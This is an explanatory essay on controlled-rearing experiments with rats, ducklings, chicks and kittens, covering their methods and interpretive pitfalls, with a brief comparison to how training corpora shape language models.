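# Controlled rearing and predicting which dispositions emerge from training data

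## What controlled rearing is and what it can show

Controlled rearing is a method for finding out how experience shapes behaviour. An experimenter chooses every relevant feature of an animal's surroundings, raises the animal there, and then tests what it can do or what it prefers. Zoologists and psychologists developed the method on birds, rats and monkeys. More recently, computer scientists and linguists have applied the same reasoning to programs that learn from images or text. In all this work, researchers want to know what a learner will come to do and prefer, given what it will experience.

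A duckling on a pond has both a duck's genes and a duck's upbringing, so watching it cannot separate what each contributes. To separate them, a researcher has to change the upbringing. Nobody can ethically do that to children. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) recounts, however, that the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II had infants raised without any human language to find out whether they would speak Hebrew, Latin, Greek or their mothers' tongue.

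An *invariance* means giving the same response to a thing despite a change in how it appears, as when a person recognises a mug from above as well as from the side. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to prefer, avoid or do something across situations, including new ones. A child has a disposition to share if they share sweets at home and then share a toy with a stranger on holiday, but has learned something narrower if they share only when a parent is watching.

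An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour some generalizations over others that fit its experience equally well. A toddler who hears the word "dog" while looking at a brown spaniel could take it to mean that particular animal, anything brown, or anything with four legs. All of these fit the experience, so the choice among them must depend on something in the toddler. A *sensitive period* is a stage of development in which experience has a stronger or more lasting effect than it does later. People who move to a new country at four usually pick up the local accent, unlike most people who move at forty.

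Controlled rearing can isolate the effect of one part of an animal's upbringing. *Developmental–Behavioral Initiation of Evolutionary Change* (Gottlieb, 2002) describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist Hymovitch kept young rats in four kinds of housing and tested them in the Hebb–Williams maze, a difficult series of problems. Rats from a narrow "stovepipe" cage, where they could move and see little, made 223 errors. Rats from an enclosed running wheel, where they got plenty of exercise but saw just as little, made 235. Rats from small mesh cages that restricted movement but were moved around the laboratory every day made only 140, about as few as the 137 made by rats from a large shared enclosure full of ramps and blind alleys. A lack of varied sights apparently hurt the rats' performance more than a lack of exercise did.

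Hymovitch then varied the order of the housing. Rats that lived in the rich enclosure from day 30 to day 75, and in the stovepipe for the next 45 days, made 161 errors, close to the 152 made by rats that never left the enclosure. Rats housed in the reverse order made 248 errors, no better than the 221 made by rats kept in ordinary cages throughout. Early housing affected performance far more than later housing. None of these differences appeared in a simpler maze, so a test that is too easy can fail to detect the effects of rearing.

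### Remove, replace, contradict

In the most common design, the experimenter removes an experience. If the ability develops anyway, that experience was not necessary for it. The animal may still have needed other experiences that the experimenter did not think to remove. The removed experience may also play a part in ordinary lives, since an animal may have two ways to develop the same ability and use the second only when the first is unavailable. Warstadt and Bowman make the corresponding point about inborn knowledge. Even if a learner can manage without some built-in advantage, people may still have it, because an individual who starts out knowing something is ahead of one who must learn it.

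If the ability does not develop, the animal may normally learn it from whatever was missing, but the failure can have many other causes. An animal raised in a dark room may fail a vision test because its eyes have deteriorated, or because the bright test room frightens it. A removal experiment therefore needs a comparison group that has lost a similar amount of experience unrelated to the ability.

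A replacement experiment substitutes one stimulus for another, for instance by playing a duckling a hen's call where it would normally hear a duck's. If the animal comes to prefer the substitute, exposure can determine what it prefers, and one can begin to predict the preference from the exposure. If the animal still prefers the usual stimulus, which it has never encountered, something other than that exposure must favour the usual stimulus. The animal may come to prefer some substitutes and not others, and this pattern gives a rough picture of the learner's inductive bias.

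Contradiction is a harsher form of controlled rearing, in which the learner's experience conflicts with what it would otherwise come to expect. For example, a child might live in a house where balls that roll behind the sofa are never there when anyone looks. If the child keeps looking behind the sofa, the expectation that hidden things persist is strong enough to withstand a good deal of contrary evidence. If the child gives up, experience can overturn the expectation, but that does not show that experience built it. Similarly, many people learn to like black coffee, but that does not mean they had to learn their initial dislike of bitterness. It is probably more useful to measure the dose of contrary experience the learner needs before it changes.

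### Lorenz, Lehrman and the isolated animal

Biologists argued for decades over the inference from removal. Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who founded ethology with Niko Tinbergen, defended it. Ethology studies behaviour as an evolved characteristic, like a beak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists the early ethologists' marks of an innate behaviour: it has a constant form, it is typical of the species, it develops in socially isolated animals, and it appears complete in animals that have had no chance to practise. Their main tool was the "deprivation experiment". For example, a researcher would raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If the bird sang the normal song the following spring, the ethologists concluded that the song was innate.

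Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist, attacked this reasoning in 1953. He argued that the experiment shows only that a trait can develop without the particular factors the experimenter controlled, not that the trait is innate. An isolated animal still experiences warmth, light, food, the feel of its own limbs and the sound of its own voice, and any of these may matter in ways that nobody would guess. In one later example, newly hatched chicks that could not see their own toes for two days stared at mealworms but did not eat them as chicks normally do.

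The two camps met at a conference in Paris in 1954, and *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) republishes their discussion. Otto Koehler, a German ethologist on Lorenz's side, argued that if several isolated animals all act alike, heredity must be the reason. Lehrman answered that isolation can show that some kinds of experience are irrelevant, but not where, or at what age, the "innateness" comes in. Koehler's argument also leaves out the fact that isolated animals share their isolation as well as their heredity.

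In a 1989 study that Gottlieb reports, Hood and Cairns worked with two lines of mice, one bred for high aggression and the other for low aggression. In every generation, the young males had lived alone from weaning until they first met another male three to four weeks later, and the two lines then differed greatly in how often they attacked. When Hood and Cairns raised half the males of each line in groups, the difference disappeared among those males. Living alone was therefore one of the conditions that produced the fighting, rather than a neutral background for observing the effects of heredity.

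Tinbergen came to accept Lehrman's view, and in 1963 he wrote that the conclusion of a deprivation experiment "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms". *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* notes that Lorenz never gave up his sharp division between the innate and the learned, though in 1965 he restated it, now holding that what is innate is information. A worker's palms develop calluses where the skin has rubbed, but ostriches hatch with calluses already at their pressure points. On his view, because this fit between body and world exists before any rubbing, it can only have come from natural selection, through the genome. Likewise, a stickleback that has never seen a rival's red belly and attacks the first red-bellied dummy it meets must have inherited some information about rivals.

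Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, quotes Lorenz as saying that a fish's failure to attack would not prove that the response depends on learning. The experimenter might have withheld "building stones" that normal growth requires, or the test might lack the stimulus that triggers the behaviour. Senchuk argues that the result is just as ambiguous when the behaviour does appear. He imagines a chick embryo that learns to peck at red spots on the inside of its eggshell and so pecks at red seeds after hatching. An experimenter who kept red things from the hatchling and then offered it a red seed would call the pecking innate. Lorenz's answer to such cases was that evolution may supply an "innate schoolmarm", an inherited mechanism through which the young animal learns what it needs. Senchuk then supposes that the spots form only within a certain range of outside temperatures,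 which makes it hard to say whether the chick's learning is due to the inherited mechanism or to the temperature.

Lorenz asked a legitimate question about how evolution fitted a species to its world. But for predicting how a particular upbringing will affect a particular animal, Tinbergen's negative statement about which experiences have been ruled out is more useful, together with a list of those that haven't.

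### The ducklings that had to hear themselves

Senchuk admitted that his egg was far-fetched, but the American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb had already found something similar in mallards. A mallard hen uses an assembly call to lead her brood off the nest. Incubator-hatched ducklings that have never heard a hen will approach this call rather than a wood duck's when both play at once. The preference is innate by the ethologists' criteria. But ducklings begin to call while still in the egg, and Gottlieb wondered whether hearing these calls contributed to the preference.

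Gottlieb (1991), *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, reports that mallards which could hear neither themselves nor their siblings before hatching lost their preference for the mallard maternal call and responded as readily to the maternal calls of other species. The embryo's call sounds nothing like the hen's to a human ear, but both have a rhythm of about four notes a second. Gottlieb (1982), *Development of species identification in ducklings*, finds that the embryo must hear its own kind of call at that rate for the hatchling to show the normal preference. Hearing it only after hatching has no effect, and by then the duckling's voice has changed and no longer has the necessary features.

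Gottlieb next tested whether ducklings could come to prefer another species' call over the mallard's. He had already induced muted ducklings to prefer a chicken's or a wood duck's call, but the mallard call was not among the choices in those tests, and he did not believe a foreign call could win against it. In the new test, ducklings that had missed the embryonic call could become attached to another species' call even with the mallard's playing beside it, while ducklings that had heard the embryonic call resisted. So the sounds a duckling normally hears in the egg both prepare it to respond to the mallard call and keep it from becoming attached to other species' calls. Gottlieb called this *experiential canalization*. Canalization is the tendency of development to keep to its normal course, a tendency biologists had usually credited to genes alone.

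This makes replacement experiments harder to interpret. A researcher who played foreign calls to ducklings that had developed normally in the egg would have seen them resist, and could easily have attributed that resistance to heredity when an earlier experience was partly responsible.

Gottlieb also distinguished three roles that experience can play. It *induces* a trait that would not appear without it, as hearing a language does for speaking that language. It *facilitates* a trait when it affects how early the trait appears. It *maintains* a trait that already exists, as regular use keeps up a second language. Researchers have to test animals at more than one age to tell these roles apart. An animal that fails a single test after deprivation may never have developed the ability, may be late in developing it, or may have had it and lost it. An animal that passes a late test may still have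 developed the ability later than others.

### A training corpus as an upbringing

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and it is trained in stages. The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The model's internal numbers start out mostly random. For each passage in an enormous body of text, called the corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Post-training usually includes some fine-tuning, and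 outside researchers also fine-tune finished models for their own purposes.

A pretraining corpus is a rearing environment in a fairly literal sense, because it holds everything the model learns from at that stage. An experimenter can search it, delete from it, and start again with an identical untrained learner, which is impossible with ducklings. Lehrman's objection still applies in a new form, because deleting every sentence on a subject leaves billions of others, and some may teach the same thing in a form the filter misses. Training by reward loosely resembles the case of the mallard egg, since the model learns from its own output. Fine-tuning differs because the model has already been trained once, and the result may depend on that earlier training. A fine-tuned model is therefore more like Hymovitch's rats that changed homes at 75 days than like a newly hatched chick.

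Warstadt and Bowman divide any learning situation into the learner's inductive bias, which includes its architecture and learning algorithm, and its environment, which includes the kind, quantity and distribution of the data. They argue that if a model still acquires some piece of grammar after the experimenter removes a supposed advantage, that grammar can be learned without the advantage. The result probably applies to people too, as long as the model had no other large advantage over them. This condition is hard to meet, since the leading models of 2022 learned from roughly a thousand times as much language as a child hears. A model's failure is weaker evidence about people, because the model also could not see, had no body and had no one to talk to.

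Language researchers have used the term "controlled rearing" for their experiments since about 2023. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trace it to papers by Frank in 2023 and by Misra and Mahowald in 2024. In their own study, they train one set of models on text from which they have removed a verb's uses in a particular construction. They also include the kind of comparison group that a removal experiment needs, training another set on text missing the same number of other sentences containing that verb.

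## Chicks raised with a single object

An experimenter who trains a language model can choose every sentence in its training data. Among animals that see well, the domestic chick probably comes closest to allowing the same control over what it sees. Unlike newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons, a chick can live alone from hatching, because it can walk on its first day and needs no parent. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, point out that a parent would spoil the experiment. As the parent turns, approaches and leaves, the newborn sees one solid object from many angles and could learn which changes in an image leave the object the same. Even a short time with a parent might matter, because an hour in an altered visual world can be enough to change how an animal's brain responds to objects.

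*Imprinting* is the process by which a young bird becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching. The object is usually the hen in a farmyard, but in a laboratory it can be a moving picture on a screen. The chick will try to stay near the object, so an experimenter can show it two objects and see which one it approaches, without training it first. Once the sensitive period for imprinting ends, after the first few days, the experimenter can test the same bird more than a hundred times without much changing its attachment.

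Wood and Wood also argue that chicks can teach us about human vision. Birds and mammals process visual input with circuits that have similar cells, connections and gene activity, although these circuits form layers in mammals and clusters in birds. The similarity makes it reasonable to look for the same effects in people, but a human infant might need experiences that a chick does not, or the reverse.

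### The chamber and the score

Justin and Samantha Wood began this work at the University of Southern California and later moved to Indiana University. They incubate their eggs in darkness because light can pass through a shell. This precaution is sensible, since Gottlieb's ducklings learned from sounds they heard before hatching. After a chick hatches, a researcher wearing night-vision goggles moves it to its own chamber.

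*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) describes the chamber as a white plastic box 66 centimetres long, 42 wide and 69 high. A monitor forms a display wall at each end. Transparent troughs in the floor hold water and food. The food is grain because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape as an object does. The only objects the experimenters supply are the ones on the screens.

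In a typical experiment, the chick spends its first week with one virtual object, which moves on one screen for two hours and then, after a minute of darkness, appears on the other. In the second week, a computer runs 24 tests a day, or 168 in all. Each test shows the imprinted object at one end of the chamber and an unfamiliar object at the other for 20 minutes. During the 40-minute rest that follows, the imprinted object appears at one end and the screen at the other is blank. Ceiling cameras record the chick's position nine times a second, day and night, and software calculates how long it spends within 22 centimetres of each screen. Because nobody judges by eye which object the chick prefers, a researcher's expectations cannot affect the count.

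The software then calculates a preference score for each test:

preference score = time by the imprinted object ÷ (time by the imprinted object + time by the unfamiliar object)

Suppose that in a 20-minute test a chick spends nine minutes by its imprinted object, six by the unfamiliar one and five in the middle of the chamber. Its score is 9 ÷ (9 + 6), or 60%, because time in the middle does not count. A chick with no preference would average 50%.

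Researchers can report either the average score or the percentage of tests on which the score was above 50%, and these can differ a lot. A chick that spent 52% of its time by the imprinted object on every test would get 52% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

A high score shows that the chick can tell the two objects apart and prefers the one it knows. A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The chick may be unable to tell the objects apart, or it may tell them apart but have no preference. The rest periods help a little, because a chick that does not stay near its object even when the other screen is blank was probably never attached to it.

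### How little a chick needs to see

Wood (2013) used these chambers to test whether a chick that had seen one object from a narrow range of angles would recognise it from others, in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), who later gave the same views to machines, describe the design in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. For a week, each of 35 chicks saw a single object turn back and forth through 60 degrees, once every six seconds. The tests then showed the object through 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised it from the familiar range and from the new ones.

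The chicks chose the familiar object even when the unfamiliar one was a closer match, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in the first week. Similarly, a mug seen from the side looks more like a jar seen from the side than like the same mug seen from above. A chick that approached whichever picture was most like the one it remembered would have gone to the wrong object, so the chicks must have been using something that stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

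Wood concluded that the machinery for invariant recognition is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain", but the experiment does not establish this. The chicks had watched their object for a week before the tests, so they may have learned to recognise it invariantly in that time. The experiment does rule out a need for many objects, a view from every side, or a hen. It does not quite show that one object is enough, since the chicks could also see the walls, the mesh floor and their grain. As Pandey and colleagues mention, they may also have seen their own feet and wings, and a foot is a solid object that a chick sees from many angles.

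In 2015, Wood and Wood limited the chicks' visual experience further. Ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, one from the front and one from 15 degrees to either side. The images changed once a second, so the object appeared to jerk back and forth. The tests covered 27 ranges of viewpoint, with the object turned by up to 60 degrees left, right, up or down. The chicks preferred their own object on 59% of the tests and spent about 57% of their time by it. Six of the ten individually did better than chance, or five without the tests from the familiar viewpoint.

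This preference is modest and depends on only about half the birds. But Wood and Wood made a good case that the chicks were not just matching pictures. They wrote one program that matched images by the brightness of each pixel and another that imitated the first stage of visual processing in the mammalian cortex, which responds to edges. Across 54 combinations of object and viewpoint, the pixel program picked the right object in 11 and the edge program in 15, while the chicks as a group spent more time by the right object in 35. The chicks also preferred the imprinted object when it appeared exactly as before, which suggests they were not simply drawn to novelty. A taste for novelty could otherwise have produced the same pattern, because the imprinted object usually looked more different from the original images than the unfamiliar one did.

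The chicks also tended to find the same viewpoints difficult. Of the 45 possible pairs of birds, 44 had positively correlated scores across viewpoints. Unlike adult humans, the chicks did not find the task harder when the viewpoint changed more, but they did worse when the object was tilted so that less of it showed. All ten birds stayed near their object during rest periods, including the ones that failed the tests, so a chick can evidently become attached to an object without being able to recognise it from a new angle.

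In *Reverse engineering the origins of visual intelligence*, Wood, Lee and colleagues (2020) summarise later work in which chicks raised with a single view of a single object recognised it from new viewpoints. The object can also be complex. In *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* (2015), the only object the chicks saw in their first week was one virtual human face. They could distinguish it from most unfamiliar faces, including ones that differed in age or gender, and from an upside-down face.

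A chick raised with one object on one background always sees the two together, so their co-occurrence doesn't show where the object ends and the background begins. An animal that learned only which things appear together might become attached to the whole scene. The Woods tested this in 2021, and *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Each of 35 chicks spent five days with one of two objects, which rotated once every 15 seconds in front of one of three background images. The tests then paired the familiar and unfamiliar objects on every combination of backgrounds, at three viewing angles.

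The hardest test put the familiar object on a new background and the new object on the familiar background, so that a chick attached to the background would prefer the new object. The chicks still preferred the familiar object, and in every other combination they preferred it well above chance. They had therefore separated the object from its background after seeing only one example of each. The object's turning may have helped, since its parts moved together while the background did not.

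### Slow and smooth motion

So far the chicks seem to need very little experience. But in most of the experiments that gave them so little, the object turned gently, and the Woods went on to ask whether this kind of motion mattered.

Some theories in computational neuroscience imply that how fast and how smoothly an object moves should affect how well a brain learns to recognize it. When a person walks round a chair, the image on the retina changes gradually, and two images a moment apart nearly always come from the same chair. A brain that treated images close together in time as views of one thing would learn, without being told, which changes leave an object the same. If chairs spun very fast or jumped from one position to another, that brain would link too few views, or the wrong ones, and would recognize objects less well.

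Wood and Wood compared slow and fast rotation in a 2016 study, which they recount in their 2024 paper. Chicks raised with a slowly turning object could recognise it from new viewpoints and at new speeds, but chicks raised with a quickly turning object could not. What the fast group had learned was distorted in the direction the object moved. This was a fairly clean replacement experiment, since the fast group still saw the object, but moving differently.

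In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* (2016), Justin Wood compared chicks raised with an object that moved smoothly to chicks raised with one that did not. The chicks raised with smooth motion learned to recognise colours and shapes, and to bind them, which means knowing which colour belongs to which shape. Binding is needed to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. All these abilities were severely impaired in the chicks raised with non-smooth motion.

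The Woods describe slow and smooth motion as necessary for object recognition, which is too strong a claim, at least for smoothness. The chicks that saw three jerky images in 2015 never saw smooth motion on a screen, and six of the ten still recognised their object. They did worse than the 2013 chicks, but they had also seen fewer distinct images (three rather than 72) and a narrower range of angles (30 degrees rather than 60), so the jerkiness may not explain the difference. The chicks raised with a single view are also evidence against the claim, because if one view is enough, smooth change from view to view cannot be essential.

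There are at least two ways to reconcile these results. The chick may produce smooth motion itself, since the image on its retina grows gradually as it walks up to a screen, whatever the object is doing. Or fast, jerky motion may impair learning while the absence of motion does not, in which case a chick's failure to learn from fast motion doesn't show that it needs slow motion. Either way, predicting what a chick will recognise requires knowing how its object moved as well as how much of it the chick saw.

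### Raised on line drawings

By 2024 the Woods had identified a third experience that might be necessary, which was seeing an object's *surface features*, the colour, texture and shading between its edges. Line drawings have no surface features, yet human adults, chimpanzees and pigeons easily recognise things in them. However, these viewers all had months or years of ordinary visual experience before they were tested. The Woods wanted to know whether a chick whose only objects were line drawings would learn to recognise them.

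In the first experiment, 11 chicks saw shaded objects (the surface group) and 12 saw line drawings (the drawing group). Each chick spent a week watching one of two objects turn through 60 degrees, and a second week taking tests that showed objects in the same style from 12 ranges of viewpoint. Every chick in the surface group did better than chance. Four of the 12 chicks in the drawing group also did, but the group as a whole did not, even though each chick had spent more than a hundred hours with its drawing.

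The group average doesn't show that results differed between the two objects. The six chicks that had imprinted on a drawing of Object 2 did better than chance, though worse than chicks raised with the shaded version. The six that had imprinted on a drawing of Object 1 did no better than chance, and if anything leaned slightly towards the other drawing. The Object 2 chicks may therefore have developed some object recognition, so the paper's claim that chicks raised on line drawings failed to develop it is not quite right.

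The results could also reflect a preference for one of the drawings. If chicks found the drawing of Object 2 a little more attractive than the drawing of Object 1, whichever object they grew up with, those raised with Object 2 would score above 50% and those raised with Object 1 would score below it, even if neither group recognised anything. The data roughly fit this pattern. With six birds in each group, it is hard to tell whether this preference or partial recognition explains the results.

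The pattern did not recur in the second experiment. Ten new chicks saw a drawing turn through a full circle every 15 seconds, a range of views six times as wide as before. Wood and Wood compared them with ten chicks that had seen a shaded object do the same. In one test, the imprinted object turned about a new axis while an unfamiliar object turned about the familiar axis. All ten chicks raised with shaded objects preferred the imprinted object, but only one of the ten raised with drawings did, and neither drawing produced a group result above chance.

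But in both experiments, the chicks raised on drawings were less attached to their object. They spent less time near it, even when the other screen was blank. A weakly attached chick will get a low preference score even if it recognises objects well. Wood and Wood answer that even the chicks most attached to their drawings did badly, and they ran a third experiment to address the problem properly.

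This time the objects were flat red shapes, such as triangles and crosses, that appeared one after another. Twelve chicks saw filled shapes and ten saw outlines in the same red. The two groups were about equally attached to what they saw, but eight of the twelve chicks in the filled group reliably preferred their own shapes to new ones, compared with one of the ten in the outline group. Weak attachment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But an outline contains much less red than a filled shape and its parts are much thinner, so a chick may find it harder to see.

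In all three experiments, the chicks that saw surfaces came from earlier studies. Chicks were therefore not randomly assigned to see drawings or surfaces, and the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as the flock the eggs came from. This probably does not explain the result, because the chambers and software were much the same throughout and the differences in the first two experiments were very large. It would matter more for a subtle effect.

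A more serious problem is that the drawing group was both raised and tested on drawings. Their low scores could mean that they had never learned to recognise objects, or that drawings are hard for any young chick to tell apart. Raising chicks with shaded objects and then testing them on drawings would help separate these explanations. If those chicks passed, experience with surfaces would account for the difference. Wood and Wood suggest a future experiment like this.

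The paper also lists some limits. The chicks saw one solid object or four flat shapes, and a wider variety of drawings might have been enough. The chicks might also have noticed that two drawings differed but treated them as the same kind of thing. Nobody yet knows why surfaces would matter. Perhaps the brain cells that detect edges need exposure to real edges, where one surface meets another, before they can respond to a bare line. Or perhaps chicks learn about an object's three-dimensional shape from the way light and shade move across it as it turns. The chicks in the drawing group did see the surfaces of the walls, the floor and their food, so if surfaces are necessary, it seems they have to be on the objects themselves.

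### Do chicks prefer slow objects?

Nearly all these results come from one laboratory, so it matters that someone else has repeated part of the work. Justin Wood had reported that chicks given equal time with a slow and a fast object came to prefer the slow one. He took this as a sign that slow objects help young animals to see accurately. Bastien Lemaire, at the University of Trento in Italy, found this surprising because experiments from the 1960s had suggested that chicks are more attracted to faster objects.

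Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, put chicks in a similar chamber for five days. An object at one end turned once every five seconds, and a matching object at the other end turned once every 1.25 seconds. With a plain blue cube, ten chicks spent 55% of their time by the faster object, which was not reliably different from chance. With irregular rounded shapes like the ones in the original study, 21 chicks spent 58% of their time by the faster object, a reliable preference.

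Lemaire then tested whether the videos' frame rate affected his results. Chicks can detect faster flicker than people can, some at up to 115 flashes a second, so they might see a video at 24 frames a second as a series of stills. The original study used that rate, while Lemaire had used 120. He repeated his experiments at 24 frames a second with 34 new chicks, and they still preferred the fast object. The share of time they spent near it fell from 70% on the first day to 59% on the fifth with cubes, and rose from 56% to 64% with rounded shapes.

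The number of pictures in the video was therefore not the explanation, but Lemaire suggested that the monitors might be. A monitor redraws its image at a fixed rate regardless of the video, and his did so 120 times a second. If the original monitors redrew more slowly, the chicks may have seen them flicker. The two laboratories may also have used different strains of chicken, and in some strains males and females have opposite preferences in certain tasks. Lemaire recorded the sex of his birds and found no difference between males and females, but the original study did not record sex.

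None of this directly contradicts the finding that chicks raised with slow objects recognise them better. The recognition studies raised different birds in different conditions and then tested what they had learned, whereas the preference studies gave every bird the same two objects and measured where it stood. A chick may prefer a faster object and still learn more from a slower one. But Lemaire's results do undermine the idea that chicks seek out the slow motion that would help them learn.

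His point about screens may matter more for the recognition studies than the preference does. At 24 pictures a second, an object that turns once in 1.25 seconds moves 12 degrees between pictures, while one that turns once in five seconds moves only three. To an animal that can see the separate pictures, the fast object also looks jerkier. If a rearing study used videos of this kind, "too fast" and "not smooth" may have been partly the same condition, and the evidence for two separate requirements would be weaker than it looks. Raising chicks with fast and slow objects on a 120-hertz screen would test this.

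### An attempt to reproduce another laboratory's result

The Woods have also been on the other side of such a disagreement. In 2016, Santolin, Rosa-Salva, Vallortigara and Regolin reported that newly hatched chicks can learn *transitional probabilities*, the chances that one thing will follow another. They showed chicks a stream of shapes in which, for example, a cross always followed a triangle, but either of two shapes could follow the cross. After two hours, the chicks spent only 37% of a six-minute test near the familiar sequence. They apparently preferred a new order, so they must have noticed the old one. Human infants do not seem to learn transitional probabilities between shapes until they are about five months old.

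Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019), in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, doubted the result, partly because the chicks in the original study had varied so much. One measure of effect size is the distance from chance divided by the standard deviation between birds. In the original study, the distance was 13 percentage points and the standard deviation was about 35, which gives an effect size of about 0.4. The automated chambers test each bird for far longer, which usually reduces the standard deviation to about 10. The same 13 points would then give an effect size of 1.3, and seven chicks would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

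They tested 12 chicks, each for 5,600 minutes, after a week with the sequence. The chicks spent 49.4% of their time by the familiar order, and not one of the 12 had a reliable preference. When the choice was between familiar and new shapes, the same birds spent 65.2% of their time by the familiar ones. This second result is important because it shows that the chambers could detect learning when it was there. (These 12 birds later served as the filled-shape group in the line-drawing study.)

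The week of exposure was much longer than the original two hours, so Wood and colleagues ran a second experiment that followed the original more closely. They preregistered it, publishing their design and analysis plan before they collected the data. Twenty-four chicks watched the sequence for two hours on their first day, spent half an hour in the dark and took a 20-minute test. The cycle then repeated eight times a day for ten days. Overall, the chicks spent 49.7% of their time by the familiar sequence, and again no individual had a reliable preference.

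This is good evidence that chicks do not come to prefer one order of shapes over another after long exposure, but weaker evidence against the original finding. The first test matches the original most closely, and its average was 52.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 76%, which includes 37%. The average for the whole first day was 51.8%, with a much narrower interval of 48% to 55%, but by the end of that day the chicks had been through the cycle several times. If a preference for the new order lasts only an hour or two, this experiment could have missed it.

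As usual, the preference score can also miss learning here. In the test of order, both screens showed the four shapes to which the chick was attached, so a chick that had noticed the order would still have had little reason to choose one screen over the other. Wood and colleagues accept that something about their method might hide this kind of learning while allowing chicks to learn shapes. They also kept the colour of the shapes the same between exposure and test, where the original study had changed it, and expected this to make the task easier.

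Both disputes show the strengths and limits of automation. Thousands of minutes of recording give a precise figure for each bird, so researchers can report that six birds out of ten succeeded instead of giving only a group average. But even a very precise result from ten chicks of one strain on one kind of screen may not hold for chicks in general.

### Which experiences the chicks needed

| Experience | Did chicks need it to recognise an object? | Evidence |
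|---|---|---|
| More than one object on the screens | No | Wood raised 35 chicks with one object each |
| Views from every side | No | The same 35 chicks saw only 60 degrees; in 2015, six of Wood and Wood's ten chicks managed with three images |
| More than one background | No | 35 chicks, in the experiment that Garimella and colleagues describe |
| Smooth motion | It helped, but some chicks managed without it | Non-smooth motion caused severe impairment in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*; six of the ten three-image chicks succeeded |
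| Slow rather than fast motion | Apparently yes, if the object rotated | Chicks raised with fast rotation failed at new viewpoints and speeds, as Wood and Wood recount |
| Surfaces on the objects | Probably, in a world of one object or four shapes | In Wood and Wood's 2024 study, 29 of 33 chicks raised with surfaces were individually above chance, against 6 of 32 raised with drawings |

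## Mammals raised without certain sights

A chick with a preference score near 50% may or may not be able to tell the two objects apart. Brain recordings can help, because they show whether any cells respond differently to the two objects. Most recordings from animals raised in unusual conditions come from mammals. Young mammals need far more care than chicks, so the groups are small, often three or four monkeys, and experimenters have less control over what each animal sees.

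### Kittens among stripes

Most cells in a cat's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at a particular orientation. For example, a cell may fire at vertical edges but hardly at all at horizontal ones, while other cells prefer angles in between. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper tested whether these preferences depend on what a kitten sees. They kept kittens in the dark from birth, except that from the age of two weeks each kitten spent about five hours a day in a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes on its wall. The kitten stood on a glass floor and wore a wide black collar that hid its body from view.

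At five months the cats seemed blind to the orientation they had not seen. When someone shook an upright rod, a cat raised with vertical stripes would play with it and a cat raised with horizontal stripes would ignore it. When the rod was horizontal, the reactions reversed. Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from 125 cells in two cats, one from each kind of cylinder, and found no cell that preferred an orientation within 20 degrees of the one that cat had not seen.

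Other laboratories had trouble reproducing this. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975 with safeguards against biased sampling of cells. They found no such effect in kittens raised in cylinders, but did find one in kittens that wore striped goggles. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* lists early studies whose results range from no cells that responded to the missing orientation to no effect at all. Head movements may explain part of the disagreement. A kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which turns vertical stripes into slanted ones on its retina, whereas goggles tilt with the head.

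Later experimenters mostly used goggles with strong cylindrical lenses, which blur every orientation but one. In *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*, eight kittens lived normally at first and then saw only vertical edges for two weeks, starting at different ages. A larger share of their visual cortex than usual came to represent vertical edges, and the effect was largest in the kitten that began wearing goggles at 27 days old. Another kitten, which wore goggles with plain lenses, developed a regular map of orientations, so wearing goggles did not by itself cause the change.

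### Retuned or lost?

Few researchers now doubt that this kind of rearing changes the cortex, but researchers have disagreed about what happens to the cells that would have preferred the missing orientations. Under the *instruction* hypothesis, these cells come to prefer the orientation the kitten sees. Under the *selection* hypothesis, they keep their original preference but respond less and less.

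The proportion of responsive cells that prefer vertical edges can be the same whether other cells switch their preference to vertical or fall silent. Suppose 25 of 100 cells in an ordinary kitten prefer edges near vertical. If 25 others switch to vertical, vertical cells make up 50 of the 100. If 50 others fall silent instead, vertical cells make up 25 of the remaining 50, which is also half. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher has to count the silent cells too.

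Blakemore and Cooper favoured instruction, the view that experience retunes cells. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* recounts that Stryker and his colleagues later found many cells in goggle-reared cats had become unresponsive or had lost their preference for any orientation. The remaining cells were arranged in the normal order, but clusters of unresponsive or unselective cells often interrupted them. It therefore seems more likely that cells lost their responses or selectivity than that experience retuned them.

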